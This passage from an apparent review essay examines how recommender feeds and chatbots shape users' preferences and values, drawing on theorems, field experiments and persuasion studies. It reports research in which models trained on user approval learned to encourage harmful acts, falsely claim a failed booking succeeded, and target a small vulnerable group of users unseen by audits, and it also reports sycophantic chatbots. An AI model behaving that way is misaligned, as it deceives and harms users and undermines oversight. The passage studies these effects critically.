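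Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the scores to get +800 assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute. So even if the scores are right, the total may not show that Bob gains more than he loses, or that the system should change him. A critic might also say that original Bob would score the first push far below −100 if he knew how many steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But changed Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose scores should count and finds serious faults in all of them.

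The scores also can't show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in another example, where an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She hates the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them when she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the feed to leave Bob alone, although the two cases are mathematically identical. The reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model, for instance from the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false.

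### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences Bob if its actions make his preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing (the inaction baseline). It has an incentive to influence him if every best plan, by the standard its designers chose, does so. A system can have such an incentive without having a motive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible might still change people's preferences as a side effect, which they would also count as an incentive.

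The baseline is harder to define in practice than in theory, because a feed has to show something, and even a list of the most recent posts affects its readers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be hard to specify, and recommend extra caution in those cases.

One theorem covers cases in which a person has an original and a changed way of scoring things, the result of each action is certain, and the change is permanent. Suppose each step is scored by the person's preferences at the time, and the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it. If the system plans over enough steps, every best plan includes changing the person's preferences.

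This happens because the system loses points once, when it makes the change, and gains points at every later step. Bob's case is slightly different because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Doing nothing scores 10. The first push scores −100, a loss of 110 points by comparison, and each later push scores 100, a gain of 90. Two later pushes more than make up the loss, so the system comes out ahead from the third step on. If changed Bob scored a push at only 10.1, the system would gain a tenth of a point per step and need 1,100 further steps to make up the loss, or about three weeks at fifty clips an evening.

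The theorem requires only that the new preference be easier to satisfy than the old one, not that it be worse or stronger. Ana's wish for a good evening with her friends depends on four people being free and nobody being in a bad mood, while a wish for furniture clips can be satisfied at any hour, and the supply never runs out. A system that scores each evening by what she wants that evening will tend to do better if she wants clips.

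But the theorem describes the best possible plan, and a real system may never find it. Training explores only some of what a system could do, and the effect of one clip on Ana's tastes three weeks later is hard to detect among everything else that happens to her. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies. Only field experiments can measure how much feeds change people.

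### Short horizons

An obvious remedy is to limit how far ahead systems plan. A system that looked only two steps ahead would leave original Bob alone, because two pushes would score 0 in total and doing nothing would score 20. A short planning horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than that to carry out, such as slowly building a habit.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show why making a system short-sighted doesn't stop it from changing preferences for the worse. A misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so she engages less from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 5 points to an honest story and 8 to clickbait, and a disillusioned reader gives 1 point to anything. A system that maximizes only the next step's points chooses clickbait. Over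 ten steps, opening with clickbait yields at most 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 points, while ten honest stories yield 50. The short-sighted system changes the reader for the worse because its choice doesn't account for the engagement it will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to learn that clickbait loses users may also be able to learn that habit-forming material keeps them. Different kinds of influence become worthwhile at different horizons, so a change that removes one kind may introduce another.

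Short horizons wouldn't protect people who had already changed, either. If Bob believed the conspiracy theories when he opened the app, he would score the next push at +100, so even a system with the shortest horizon would keep pushing.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose every version of Ana's app optimizes only for her next click, but the company tests two versions for three months and keeps whichever brings more users back. The trial favors whatever works over three months, including changing what users want, even though neither version optimizes beyond the next click.

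### Training chatbots on users' approval

Besides raters' comparisons, developers can train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This feedback costs a company nothing and reflects each user's own tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a language model to get more approval from users. They started with a small Llama model already trained to behave safely, had other language models play the users and rate its answers, and repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

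In one of the four kinds of conversation tested, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage users to give in, and even to advise them on how to do so. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme. In a third kind, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to hint that the trip was a bad idea anyway. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, though nobody had asked for it.

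The fourth setting comes closest to preference shaping. Simulated users were undecided about whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful option. As in Bob's case, the system first moves a person into a state that produces better scores and then receives those scores. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic because it guarantees that the harmful choice goes well.

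The researchers also varied how many of the AI therapist's users would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them bad advice while advising everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

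Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's results on safety tests but reduced its harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

These experiments show that a model trained on feedback that rewards manipulation will learn to manipulate, but they don't show how many real people give such feedback. The researchers wrote the rules the simulated users followed when rating answers. They also asked for hints of gullibility or dependence in the vulnerable users' descriptions, which made those users easier to spot than they might be in life. Williams and colleagues can reply that the 2% result makes the exact number less important. A more serious limitation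 for the question of values is that simulated users have no tastes that last beyond the conversation. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly endorsed what users already wanted or believed. It learned to influence the ratings, and changing someone's preferences is only one way to do that.

Williams and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2024. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. Users noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a post on 2 May, the company said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal,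 which had been limiting flattery.

According to the same post, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable numbers, so it could release a flattering model without anyone there wanting one.

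The episode supports the mechanism in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but it wasn't a controlled test. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and the explanation comes from the company itself. Nor did anyone show that the update changed what users wanted in the few days it was available. The quick withdrawal is somewhat reassuring, because users who disliked the flattery could complain publicly, and OpenAI considered those complaints as well as its ratings. But this correction depended on the flattery being obvious, and a slower change that users came to like would have produced few complaints.

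A similar difficulty arose in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some had probably found GPT-4o better for their work, while others described it as a friend. Their wish to keep it was real, but many of them could hardly have had it before they began talking to the model, and we can't tell from the protests alone how much of the wish came from training that rewarded the model for pleasing them.

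### Users who push back

In all of these models, people respond to a system without noticing how it affects them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, instead consider users who notice their opinions drifting and ignore some recommendations to stop it. These users are protecting their own tastes, whereas Shirali's users refuse items to teach the system what to show them.

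The model places an opinion, which can also be a taste in films, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the user clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion *x*₀, her latest opinion *x* and the recommended content *u*:

next opinion = α*x*₀ + β*x* + (1 − α − β)*u*

If she doesn't click, the recommendation gets no weight, and the other weights grow proportionally so that they still add up to one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that α is at least as large as β, so her innate opinion counts at least as much as her latest one.

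In their example, a user is firmly against a proposal, at −1, and the platform keeps showing her articles in favour of it, at +1. The illustrative weights are 0.3 for her innate opinion, 0.2 for her latest opinion and 0.5 for the article. If she always clicks, her opinion moves to 0 after one article and 0.2 after two, and settles at 0.25, mildly in favour. If she then stops clicking, it falls back to −0.5, −0.8 and −0.92 in three steps.

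A user who gradually gives up clicking returns to her original opinion, but loses whatever she enjoyed about the platform. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh therefore consider a milder policy, in which she sets a limit on how far she will let her opinion drift and clicks less only when it has passed that limit. In the long run, her opinion stays within the limit, and she still gets some pleasure from the content. Whether this is better for her than always clicking depends on how much she cares about keeping her opinion compared with enjoying the articles.

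Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add friends to the model. A user's probability of clicking falls to zero if both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her innate opinion. The platform then influences her only indirectly, because her friends keep clicking and their changing opinions affect hers. She still drifts less than a user who keeps clicking at a fixed rate.

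These results depend heavily on the assumption that people have a fixed innate opinion that always pulls them back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh base it on hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. Under that assumption, a user who stops clicking unsurprisingly recovers. Carroll and colleagues' theorem assumes the opposite, that a change is permanent. Real tastes probably change in both ways. Ana might forget a song the app played her all summer, but if she has spent six months learning to restore chairs, she won't lose the skill, or perhaps the pleasure, by deleting the app.

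The user must also know what her innate opinion was, notice how far she has moved and still care about the difference. This may be realistic for political opinions, since people often remember which side they were on. It is harder with tastes that change slowly, and a feed could also make her care less. The model assumes that the weight a user gives to preserving her opinion stays constant, but if Ana came to find her January self rather dull, she would see no reason to resist.

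Finally, the model treats every move away from the starting point as a loss. That suits a user who has thought her opinion through. But if a user opposed the proposal only because she had never read a good argument for it, the same policy would have her stop reading just as the arguments began to persuade her.

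## What feeds and recommenders have been shown to change

Modelers can assume that a changed taste reverts or that it lasts forever. To find out what happens to real people, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed.

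### Five outcomes, from exposure to values

If Ana's app starts showing her more furniture clips, it has changed her exposure, meaning what reaches her screen. If she then watches or shares more of them, her behaviour has changed. Her attitudes have changed if she judges a particular thing more or less favourably, such as a law on repairable goods or the people who oppose it. A taste is a lasting readiness to want or enjoy a certain kind of thing, and Ana has acquired one if, after a month without the app, she would still like to see a chair restored. Her values have changed if she treats craft as worth giving up dinners for and judges her other wants by it.

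Any of these can change without the next one changing. Ana may watch more furniture clips only because the app offers little else, and she may come to love them without thinking any less of friendship. Each is also harder to measure than the one before. A company's logs record exposure and behaviour, and a short survey can ask about attitudes. But to tell a taste from a habit of tapping whatever comes up, someone has to take the feed away and wait. Measuring values means asking people what they would stand by after some thought, not just what they like.

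Five large projects measured exposure, behaviour and attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Kalra (2025) replaced personalised ranking with random posts on an Indian video app given the pseudonym TipTop (*Hate in the Time of Algorithms*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) kept X's ranking but moved hostile political posts up or down (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization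 effects*).

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Time with the changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months |
| Kalra | 231,814, plus a survey of over 8,000 on attitudes | nearly 11 months (main results from the first) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | about 7 weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | 23 minutes on average |

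None of the five studies tested whether anyone's values had changed. The preprint of the re-ranking study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), mentions questions about personal values in the opening survey, but the researchers left them out of the closing one.

### What people watched and shared

In the first month, TipTop users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the app, about four and a half hours instead of seven. They also saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 instead of 19. Kalra identified toxic posts with a Google tool that scores how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Kalra was mainly concerned with attacks on India's Muslim minority.

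The same users shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, and their chance of sharing a toxic post once they had seen it rose by 18%. Kalra concludes that people seek out what they like when the feed stops supplying it. They did search more, but posts found that way made up only 0.01% of the posts people viewed and 0.004% of those they shared, so searching can't explain much. The users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand also reported spending more time on other apps, though this doesn't show what they watched there. A simpler explanation for the higher rate of sharing is that someone who likes to send her friends one angry post a week can do so whether the feed offers her five or three.

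At the other extreme, users who had seen hardly any toxic posts got more of them from the random feed, 13 a month instead of 10. A month of this slightly greater exposure didn't lead them to share more toxic posts than before.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) uses a large randomised experiment to study a campaign on another short-video platform that encouraged users to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform boosted clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who got the boost, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

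Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, learned this from their response to the sleep clips, and went on recommending celebrities afterwards. That is plausible, and it wouldn't require any change in the viewers. But the clips might also have given some viewers a new interest in celebrities, and the viewing figures would look much the same. On either explanation, part of the lasting effect was a change in the software's estimates.

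Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment with roughly 2,000 Americans showed that people do not always endorse their own use of social media and similar apps. Giving participants the option to set limits on their phones cut their use of these apps by 16% over 12 weeks.

To test for habit, the researchers in the same experiment paid some participants to cut down for three weeks, and their use fell by almost an hour a day. It was still about 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So a change in behaviour can outlast its cause, although this one was fading.

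### What people thought

Attitudes changed less than behaviour, and whether they changed at all depended on what the researchers altered. In the Meta study, people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but after three months their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party were no different from those of people with the ranked feed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one. Kalra also found no difference in political attitudes, in a survey precise enough to rule out gaps as small as five percentage points.

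Liu and colleagues tested a much shorter exposure. In three of their four experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and after each one they picked the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version two did. The slant changed what people watched. For instance, the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower in the slanted version than in the balanced one, about the same drop that picking at random would have produced. Participants' views on the policies hardly moved, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

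In a 23-minute viewing session, the opening video, which the researchers assigned, shifted moderates' attitudes to gun control, sometimes by two or three times the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. The slant of the later recommendations mattered less, perhaps because it changed only one or two of the videos each person saw. In the fourth experiment, people couldn't choose what to watch, and the researchers showed some of them increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, but this didn't substantially radicalise them.

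Re-ranking hostile posts had a clearer effect. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or distrust of other people, and a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these features up or down the feed. After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group, on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility.

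Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the time they spent there didn't detectably change, so a company that tracked only engagement would have missed the changed feeds' effects. The feeds also raised or lowered people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but this effect was gone by the closing survey. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

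### Turning the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. About a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed, and those who were assigned to switch to the ranked feed moved to the right on several current political questions. After seven weeks, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, and gave somewhat more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side didn't change.

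The remaining participants had been on the ranked feed from the start. When the researchers moved some of them to the chronological feed, none of their political attitudes changed significantly, so turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect to turning it on.

The two results come from different people, and nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then switched off again, so the results don't prove that its influence is irreversible. Those who had sought out the chronological feed were on average older, better educated and keener on news. Gauthier and colleagues got the same results after adjusting for such differences, but they concede that something they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain both why some people avoid the ranked feed and why they react to it differently.

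The researchers attribute this to whom people follow. Users who were new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Users who left it kept following the same accounts, whose posts make up the chronological feed. The researchers calculated that if the newly exposed users had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had used the chronological feed throughout.

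If this is right, part of what persists is the list of accounts that users follow on X. Suppose Ana followed three furniture restorers in March because her app recommended them. She turns off the recommendations in June, but the restorers' posts still fill her feed. She might keep viewing them because she still likes them, or only because she hasn't got round to unfollowing the restorers. To find out which, she would have to clear her follow list as well.

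The explanation also makes the Meta result weaker evidence that ranked feeds have no effect. By 2020, many Facebook users had spent years joining groups and following pages that ranked feeds had shown them. Switching them to a chronological feed for three months left those groups and pages in place, so the experiment could have missed effects that had built up over those years. Experiments in which people leave a platform also remove the accounts they follow, and one of these, on Facebook in 2018, reduced political polarization.

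### Tastes

Kalra argues that users' tastes are largely fixed. A mathematical model fitted to the TipTop data implies that cutting someone's exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces the toxic share of what they pass on by only 0.16%. But the model assumes that tastes are fixed, and it measures each user's taste for toxic posts by the proportion of such posts the algorithm showed them before the experiment. The average user in the sample had joined in 2022, so the algorithm had already had time to help form those tastes.

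The experiment suggests that a month of random posts didn't erase the inclinations people already had. But a taste someone had picked up from the app the year before would last through that month just as well as one she had grown up with, so the experiment doesn't help determine whether a taste came from the app or the user.

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring enjoyment itself. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported several in which people rated television programmes or jokes after seeing a recommender's supposed prediction of how much they would like each one. The researchers had manipulated the predictions, and people rated the same programme or joke higher when the prediction was high. A recommendation can therefore change how much people say they enjoy something they have just seen, but these results don't establish whether they would still enjoy it more a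 month later.

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured choices rather than enjoyment in an online music market. Over 14,000 visitors listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. The researchers split some of these visitors into eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but many of those in between were hits in one world and flops in another. This could happen without any listener's taste in music changing. It is a small-scale failure of coherence, because anyone deriving the merit of a middling song from people's choices would have got different answers in different worlds.

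### Weeks and years

The experiments support only modest claims about persistence. Opinions on current issues can shift within seven weeks and feelings about opponents within one, but nobody checked months later whether these shifts had lasted. Tastes, as far as behaviour reveals them, can last a month without the feed that used to serve them. The evidence on values is only indirect. Party loyalty didn't change, and it may be the closest thing to a value in these studies, since people use it to judge many other things. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a several-week experiment to shift. That may well be right, but the experiment would have had the same result if such identities never shifted.

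A result of "no effect" means no effect large enough to detect. Suppose a feed cooled Ana's feelings towards some group by 0.2 degrees a month. After seven weeks, they would have cooled by about a third of a degree, and a study like Piccardi and colleagues', designed to detect differences of about 2 degrees, would almost certainly miss it. After ten years at that rate, they would have cooled by 24 degrees.

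Extrapolating from a short-term effect that researchers did find is just as risky. If people's feelings warmed by 2.11 degrees every week, they would warm by about 110 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The effect has to level off or fade at some point, and we can't determine when from a week of data.

Even a long experiment on individuals could miss a large effect for another reason. TipTop randomised the feeds of only 1% of its users, so the people who made the posts had no reason to make different ones, and everyone in the study still lived among people with ordinary feeds. The comparison is clean, but if feeds have changed what people make, joke about and expect of one another, they have changed it for both groups, and the comparison will show no difference. According to the relational accounts of value, this kind of change would matter most.

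Surveys that cover many years avoid some of these problems but have a worse one, which is that they can't easily show whether the feed changed what people care about. If a survey found that people who had watched craft videos for a decade cared more about craft than others did, they might have cared about it first and gone looking for the videos. Or something else, such as retirement, might have given them time for both the videos and the craft. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of observational research on political media, which often confuses the persuasiveness of the material with the choices of people who already agreed with it. Following the same people over the years would help by showing which came first, but an interest can grow for other reasons while the feed merely adjusts to it.

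National trends are no easier to interpret. Americans became more hostile to the opposing party as social media spread, but their hostility was already rising before feeds existed. In 2017, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported that polarization since 1996 had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. This counts against feeds as the main cause, though feeds may still affect older people indirectly, for example through television programmes made by people who use social media heavily.

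A better test would randomly assign different feeds to people who had just joined a platform and follow them for several years. The researchers would then remove the feeds and the followed accounts, wait a few months, and ask people what they still enjoyed and what they thought worth caring about. Randomising would be easy because platforms do it constantly; Kalra had to set aside a comparison group on TipTop to keep the company's other experiments from interfering. Keeping participants would be harder, since people with the random feed on TipTop were more likely to leave the app within the first month.

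## What conversations with chatbots have been shown to change

A chatbot can ask Ana for her reasons and answer them, while a feed can only choose what to show her next, so a chatbot may be able to change more than her viewing habits. None of the large experiments on feeds tested whether anyone's values changed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that five-minute conversations changed people's moral values for at least two weeks.

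### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of just under 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated how immoral each behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the behaviour again. In four of these conversations the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating, while in the other four, as a control, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight behaviours a third time.

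If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by raising the manager's motives or the pressure he was under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view by raising harms the participant might have overlooked. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed to make these points through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which view it was arguing for.

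Only 26 of the people who came back had data for the stricter condition, because the others had given no low ratings to the scenarios the chatbot discussed.

| Condition | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | the same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | the same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
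| Pushed towards leniency | all 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | all 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one, and Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the influence. That doesn't follow, since someone can find two chatbots equally convincing and still suspect that one is designed to influence them.

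### Persuasion or regression to the mean

The sample is small and young, and the figures for the stricter condition come from 26 people. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the results apply at most to chatbots that someone has set up to change people's moral judgements.

The rule for choosing a direction causes a more serious problem. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ones up, but unusually high ratings tend to fall the next time anyway, and unusually low ones tend to rise, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a participant would rate the manager 7 on most days, but gives him an 8 on the day of the experiment because her own boss has just annoyed her. Two weeks later she will probably say 7, even if she has discussed it with nobody. The steady control average doesn't rule out regression, because the falls and rises can cancel out.

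Teng and colleagues reply to this in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into high and low groups. Right after the harmless chats, neither group had changed significantly, but the ratings of the discussed scenarios had. By the follow-up, the high control ratings had fallen, as regression predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed at the level measured right after the conversation. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, independently of regression.

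The reply works better for the immediate change than for the lasting one. If the high control ratings fell over the two weeks and the pushed ratings didn't, the gap between them narrowed. Measuring how much of the persuasion remained would require comparing the first and third ratings in both groups, but the supplement compares the second and third. Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over time. Among all 47 people, ratings in the lenient condition fell by another 0.17 points after the conversation, but the control ratings also fell by 0.17 points.

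Even the immediate change has a second possible explanation. A participant who has spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs can remember giving the manager an 8 and repeat it. One who has spent that time discussing the manager has a reason to think again, and may arrive at her usual 7 whatever the chatbot said. A chatbot that discussed the manager without taking sides would have been a better control, and randomizing the direction of persuasion for every participant would have removed most of the problem with regression. The chatbot probably did persuade some people on the day, especially towards strictness, where the change was largest, but it is unclear how much of that effect remained two weeks later.

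### Whether a rating is a value

Suppose Ana rates the manager 8, and the chatbot asks whether the owner might have forced him to do it. She hadn't thought of that, and lowers her rating to 7. She may care about fairness as much as before and have changed only her beliefs about this manager, just as the clips in the earlier example could change what she believed about her friends without changing how much she valued company. This kind of change was likely because the chatbot had instructions to bring up motives, missing information and whether the harm could be undone, which are all facts about the case.

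Three of the eight scenarios involve favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes on a friend's case, and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. If a conversation about the manager had changed how much Ana minds favouritism, her ratings of the judge and the player should have changed too. Teng and colleagues report no such comparison. They did ask how much punishment each person deserved, and the answers shifted only weakly in the direction the chatbot had argued, with no significant change where it had argued for leniency. They point out that people judge punishment separately from wrongness and that the chatbot had targeted only wrongness. That is reasonable, but one would expect a changed value to affect some judgements the chatbot had not targeted.

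A defender could answer that a value consists largely of judgements like these. Someone who excuses one unfair manager after another has stopped being strict about fairness, whatever she says about her principles. Enough changed ratings could therefore amount to a changed value, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Slanted help with writing

Most people go to a chatbot for help with something, and that help may be slanted. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' (2023) *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

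*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. An AI assistant offered them slanted suggestions for finishing their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

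*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant put less effort into searching their memory for ideas and more into evaluating and developing its suggestions. If Ana wrote about friendship without the assistant, she might remember the night a friend drove across town with soup. With a suggestion already on the screen, she considers whether she agrees with it, and even if she doesn't, she may never think of that night.

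Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift. The result surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier work.

More specific warnings can make chatbots somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot about a belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell 28% less among participants who had first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's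 leaders. A warning that didn't say whom the bias favoured had a significantly smaller effect.

The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, which may explain the difference between the two studies. People can argue more easily with a chatbot that has stated its case than with a half-finished sentence that appears in their own paragraph. But the warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment activated people's party loyalty, which is not the same as helping them judge the argument, and made them more resistant to a correction that most academic economists would endorse. Most of the chatbot's influence survived the warning.

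### Slant that nobody ordered

In the writing studies, researchers introduced the slant on purpose. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side. According to a press release on the study, *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read summaries by GPT-4o or from Wikipedia of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says that asking a chatbot for historical facts can influence people's opinions even if the facts are accurate and nobody has prompted it to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts.

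The comparison with Wikipedia shows a difference between two sources but not which of them is slanted, since any summary of a strike has to leave some things out. An opinion about a strike a century ago is also an attitude rather than a value. The result still matters because, if looking something up can shift a person's attitudes, a company can influence its users without trying to persuade them of anything.

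### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Training chatbots on users' approval can make them flatter users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models, on average, told 51% of them that they were not.

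The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read one AI response to it. Those who read a flattering response were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who read a more critical one. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right. Even so, they rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

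Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether people later apologised. They also didn't include people who had no conversation, so the flattering chatbot may have hardened people, the critical one may have softened them, or both. Their further analysis suggests that the two chatbots had different effects because the flattering one mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things.

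On relational accounts, a chatbot's advice matters even if nobody's values change. Suppose Ana forgets a friend's birthday and asks a chatbot whether she should feel bad. It tells her that she has been under a lot of pressure and that a real friend would understand. If she doesn't ring, and the friend takes her silence as indifference, the friendship suffers.

### Real donations, and ten months later

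Giving a rating or stating an intention costs participants nothing, so researchers have also measured whether conversations change how much money people donate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked with a version of Claude, and others with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with the canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more.

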